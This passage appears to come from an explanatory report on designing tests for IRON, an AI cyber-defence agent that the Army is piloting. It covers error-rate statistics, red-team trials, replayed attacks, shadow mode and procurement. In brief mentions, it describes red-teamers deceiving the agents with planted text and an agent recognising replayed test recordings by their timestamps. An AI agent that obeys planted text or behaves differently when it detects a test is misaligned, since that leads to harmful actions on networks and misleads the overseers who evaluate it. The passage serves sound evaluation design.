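| Response at machine speed | Time from the first alert to containment, for typical and slow cases | The clock stops when IRON sends a command, although the attacker still has access |
| Few false positives | Share of correct actions in each response tier, and share of planted attacks missed | Many easy firewall blocks hide a few wrong server isolations |
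| An undo function | Share of actions that analysts reverse as mistakes, and time until they do | Nobody notices the mistake |
| A complete audit trail | Share of commands in the PEPs' own records that have a matching service ticket | Testers compare the tickets only with IRON's own log |
| Integration with existing tools | Share of commands that each tool carries out correctly | Vendors choose the newest part of the network for the test |
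| Low token costs | Full cost per real incident, including analysts' time | Vendors leave out the cost of investigating false alarms |
| No larger attack surface | Share of red-team attempts that cause a harmful action or hide an attack | The red team attacks the computers but never the agents |

The measured containment time depends heavily on the definition of containment. In the invented case of the clerk's stolen password, IRON isolated her laptop about four minutes after the alert. But if the attacker kept using the password from another computer until an analyst disabled the account at 09:50, containment took more than 35 minutes. Timing the Army's analysts in the same way would provide a baseline.

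Accuracy has to be reported separately for each tier. Suppose IRON makes 990 firewall blocks, of which 980 are right, and isolates ten command servers, of which five are right. Its overall accuracy is 98.5%, although half of its most disruptive actions are wrong.

The share undone also needs a careful definition, because analysts eventually release almost every isolated computer, including those that were infected. The service ticket should record why someone reversed the action. Even then, the share undone is only a minimum estimate of the error rate. If IRON wrongly isolates ten of 200 laptops and analysts recognise six of the mistakes, the share undone is 3% but the error rate is 5%.

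Token costs may matter less while analysts review every case. Suppose IRON uses $3 of tokens on a case and an analyst spends ten minutes reviewing it, at $60 an hour. The case costs $13, so halving the token cost saves less than 12%. If IRON later works alone, tokens become the main cost, and a cheaper model saves a much larger share of the total.

The red team, the staff who play the attacker, would be the hardest part to organise well. It should attack ordinary computers without warning the vendors. In separate trials, it should try to deceive the agents with planted text or provoke them into isolating healthy machines. The Army should report those results separately, because an agent that finds intruders well may still be easy to deceive. The team should also leave some days free of attacks, because otherwise an agent that assumes every alert is genuine will look better than it is.

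### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose IRON isolates 300 laptops in a test and every isolation is right. That sounds convincing, but it leaves room for a fairly high error rate. If the true chance of a wrong isolation is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A system with an error rate of 1% would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of getting all 300 test actions right. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance, which here is just under 1%. An error rate of 1% means about 100 wrong actions in every 10,000.

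There is a convenient shortcut. After *n* independent trials with no mistakes, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Lower error rates therefore take many more trials to demonstrate:

| Highest error rate to be ruled out | Trials needed without a mistake | Wrong actions in 10,000 at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

The amount of testing needed depends on the action. A 1% error rate might be tolerable for brief firewall blocks, since each one soon ends by itself, but it would be much too high if IRON isolated command servers without approval. The Army also has to test each function separately, because 300 correct firewall blocks are not evidence about patches. Ruling out a 1% error rate for each of the seven functions would take about 2,100 trials.

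One mistake need not end a test, but the Army would then need 473 trials instead of 299 to reach the same upper bound of 1% on the error rate. It should decide beforehand how mistakes will affect the test. If vendors may restart the count after every mistake, they can eventually pass by luck. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of at least one perfect run in ten attempts of 300 trials each. Short development sprints make restarting more tempting, because each small fix provides an excuse to do it.

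A real fix, a new AI model or a change to the agent's instructions makes earlier test results less relevant. The Army could keep a fixed library of test cases and run them automatically after each change, along with some new cases that the vendors have never seen. Without the new cases, the vendors might end up tuning IRON to the library.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the red team writes ten attack scripts and runs each one 30 times. That makes 300 runs, but if IRON always handles a given script the same way, only ten of the results are independent. Even if IRON succeeds against all ten scripts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. It would be much better to vary the attacker's methods, the time of day, the equipment and the part of the network, even if that meant fewer runs.

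### Quiet weeks, replayed attacks and shadow mode

A few quiet weeks on the live network would provide little evidence about whether IRON can stop an attack. If analysts see no intrusion, either there was none, or IRON and everyone else missed it. Even if there were three intrusions and IRON caught them all, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37%.

Quiet weeks are much better for counting false positives. In the earlier example with a million alerts a day, isolating command servers was worthwhile only if IRON wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.004% of harmless alerts. Showing that IRON meets this limit would take about 75,000 independent harmless alerts without a mistake. The network would produce that many in under two hours, but most might come from the same few detection rules. A test over several weeks and sites would be more representative, and analysts would only need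 to investigate the alerts that IRON flagged.

To measure missed attacks, the Army has to supply the attacks. A red team that needed a day for each would take more than a working year to complete 300. Replaying recorded attacks is faster. Testers can feed hundreds of recordings to IRON, and they already know the right answers. They could also mix a few recordings into a normal day's alerts, so that attacks are as rare as in practice. They would first have to change the dates, host names and addresses, or an agent might recognise a recording by its old timestamps.

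Because a recorded attacker cannot react, replays are good for testing judgement but weak for testing containment. If IRON isolates a laptop during a replay, the recording continues unchanged, so the testers cannot see whether the attacker would have switched to another account. Testing containment requires a live red team on a test network.

Shadow mode would let the Army test IRON's decisions on its real network without the risk of a wrong action. IRON would investigate live alerts and choose a command for each, which the software would store instead of passing to a PEP. Analysts would handle the alerts as usual, and testers could later compare their actions with IRON's commands. If an analyst isolated the clerk's laptop at 10:05 and IRON had recommended it at 09:18, acting on the recommendation could have isolated the laptop up to 47 minutes sooner.

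The analysts should not see IRON's recommendations during this comparison, because they may follow them and make the agreement look better than it should. Disagreements need a separate review, because the analyst may be wrong. Suppose IRON recommends isolating 40 computers in a month and the analysts isolate only 25. The other 15 may be false positives or attacks that the analysts missed. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the alerts that both IRON and the analysts dismissed, because reviewing disagreements would not reveal mistakes that both made.

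Shadow mode doesn't test the effects of IRON's actions, which is a serious limitation. A command that looks correct in the log might fail on an old server or cut off a system that nobody had listed as important. If the shadow mode results are good, the Army could let IRON carry out brief firewall blocks at one site, then isolate office laptops, and require human approval for every other action.

ARCYBER's own agents have followed a roughly similar path, from a sandbox to supervised work on the network. Nobody has said that IRON will do the same or run in shadow mode. But ARCYBER is to operate IRON, so its governance board would be an obvious place to decide when the agents may move to the next stage. To decide, the board would need the results and number of trials for each type of action.

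### What success could lead to

A successful pilot could lead to a production contract. Under ICED-603, an official determines in writing whether the prototype has met all its agreed criteria. The Army may then award a follow-on production contract without another competition, and this contract can be much larger than the prototype agreement. Both provisions refer to the open solicitation, so they probably apply to Project Griffin if it uses a prototype agreement. A defence procurement rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, requires the original solicitation and agreement to have provided for follow-on production.

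The rule saves time, but it makes the test more important because the firms the Army turned down would have no second chance to show that their agents are more accurate or cheaper. The project office will want its pilot to succeed, and the vendors stand to win a large contract. It would help if someone outside both groups ran the final test. ARCYBER has a stronger reason to be strict, because it will have to deal with the agents' mistakes.

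Not every part of the system has to succeed. Under ICED-603, the Army may put any complete and useful part of a prototype into production before the rest is finished. It could adopt IRON's investigations and service tickets while leaving every isolation to an analyst. That would be sensible if the agents judged alerts well but had not completed enough trials to act alone.

The Army can move to production quickly. It opened a call for electronic warfare equipment in April 2026 and by September had awarded production contracts worth nearly $196 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts*). The executive office behind that call also oversees Project Griffin. But those contracts were for sensors, and an error by IRON could disconnect a supply server, which a faulty sensor would not do. IRON should therefore need more testing before the Army buys it on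 that scale.

The project could succeed technically and still end for lack of money. Pugh told Breaking Defense that AI would be a budget priority for the Army's cyber work for at least the next fiscal year, but he was still asking for dedicated funds. According to Sweetspot, the Army would also have to notify Congress of any award of more than $100 million under a commercial call.

The running cost matters as much as the purchase price. ICED-603 asks firms to estimate the total cost of ownership over five years, including software, licences and maintenance. The same request would suit Project Griffin, because Wayne Sok worries that a cheap pilot will turn into an expensive service. If a test site produces 2% of the Army's alerts and IRON costs $200,000 a year to run there, running it across the whole network would cost $10 million a year, assuming costs rise in proportion to alerts. The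 estimate should also include the cost of having people review IRON's work and of retesting it after each change of model.

The Army could also postpone the decision. It opened its Data Operations Center in April 2026 as a six-month pilot, then extended it by a year to give senior leaders more time to decide its future (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). Extending Project Griffin would be reasonable if the Army used the time to run more trials. But without pass marks, it could keep extending the pilot without ever having to say whether IRON works.
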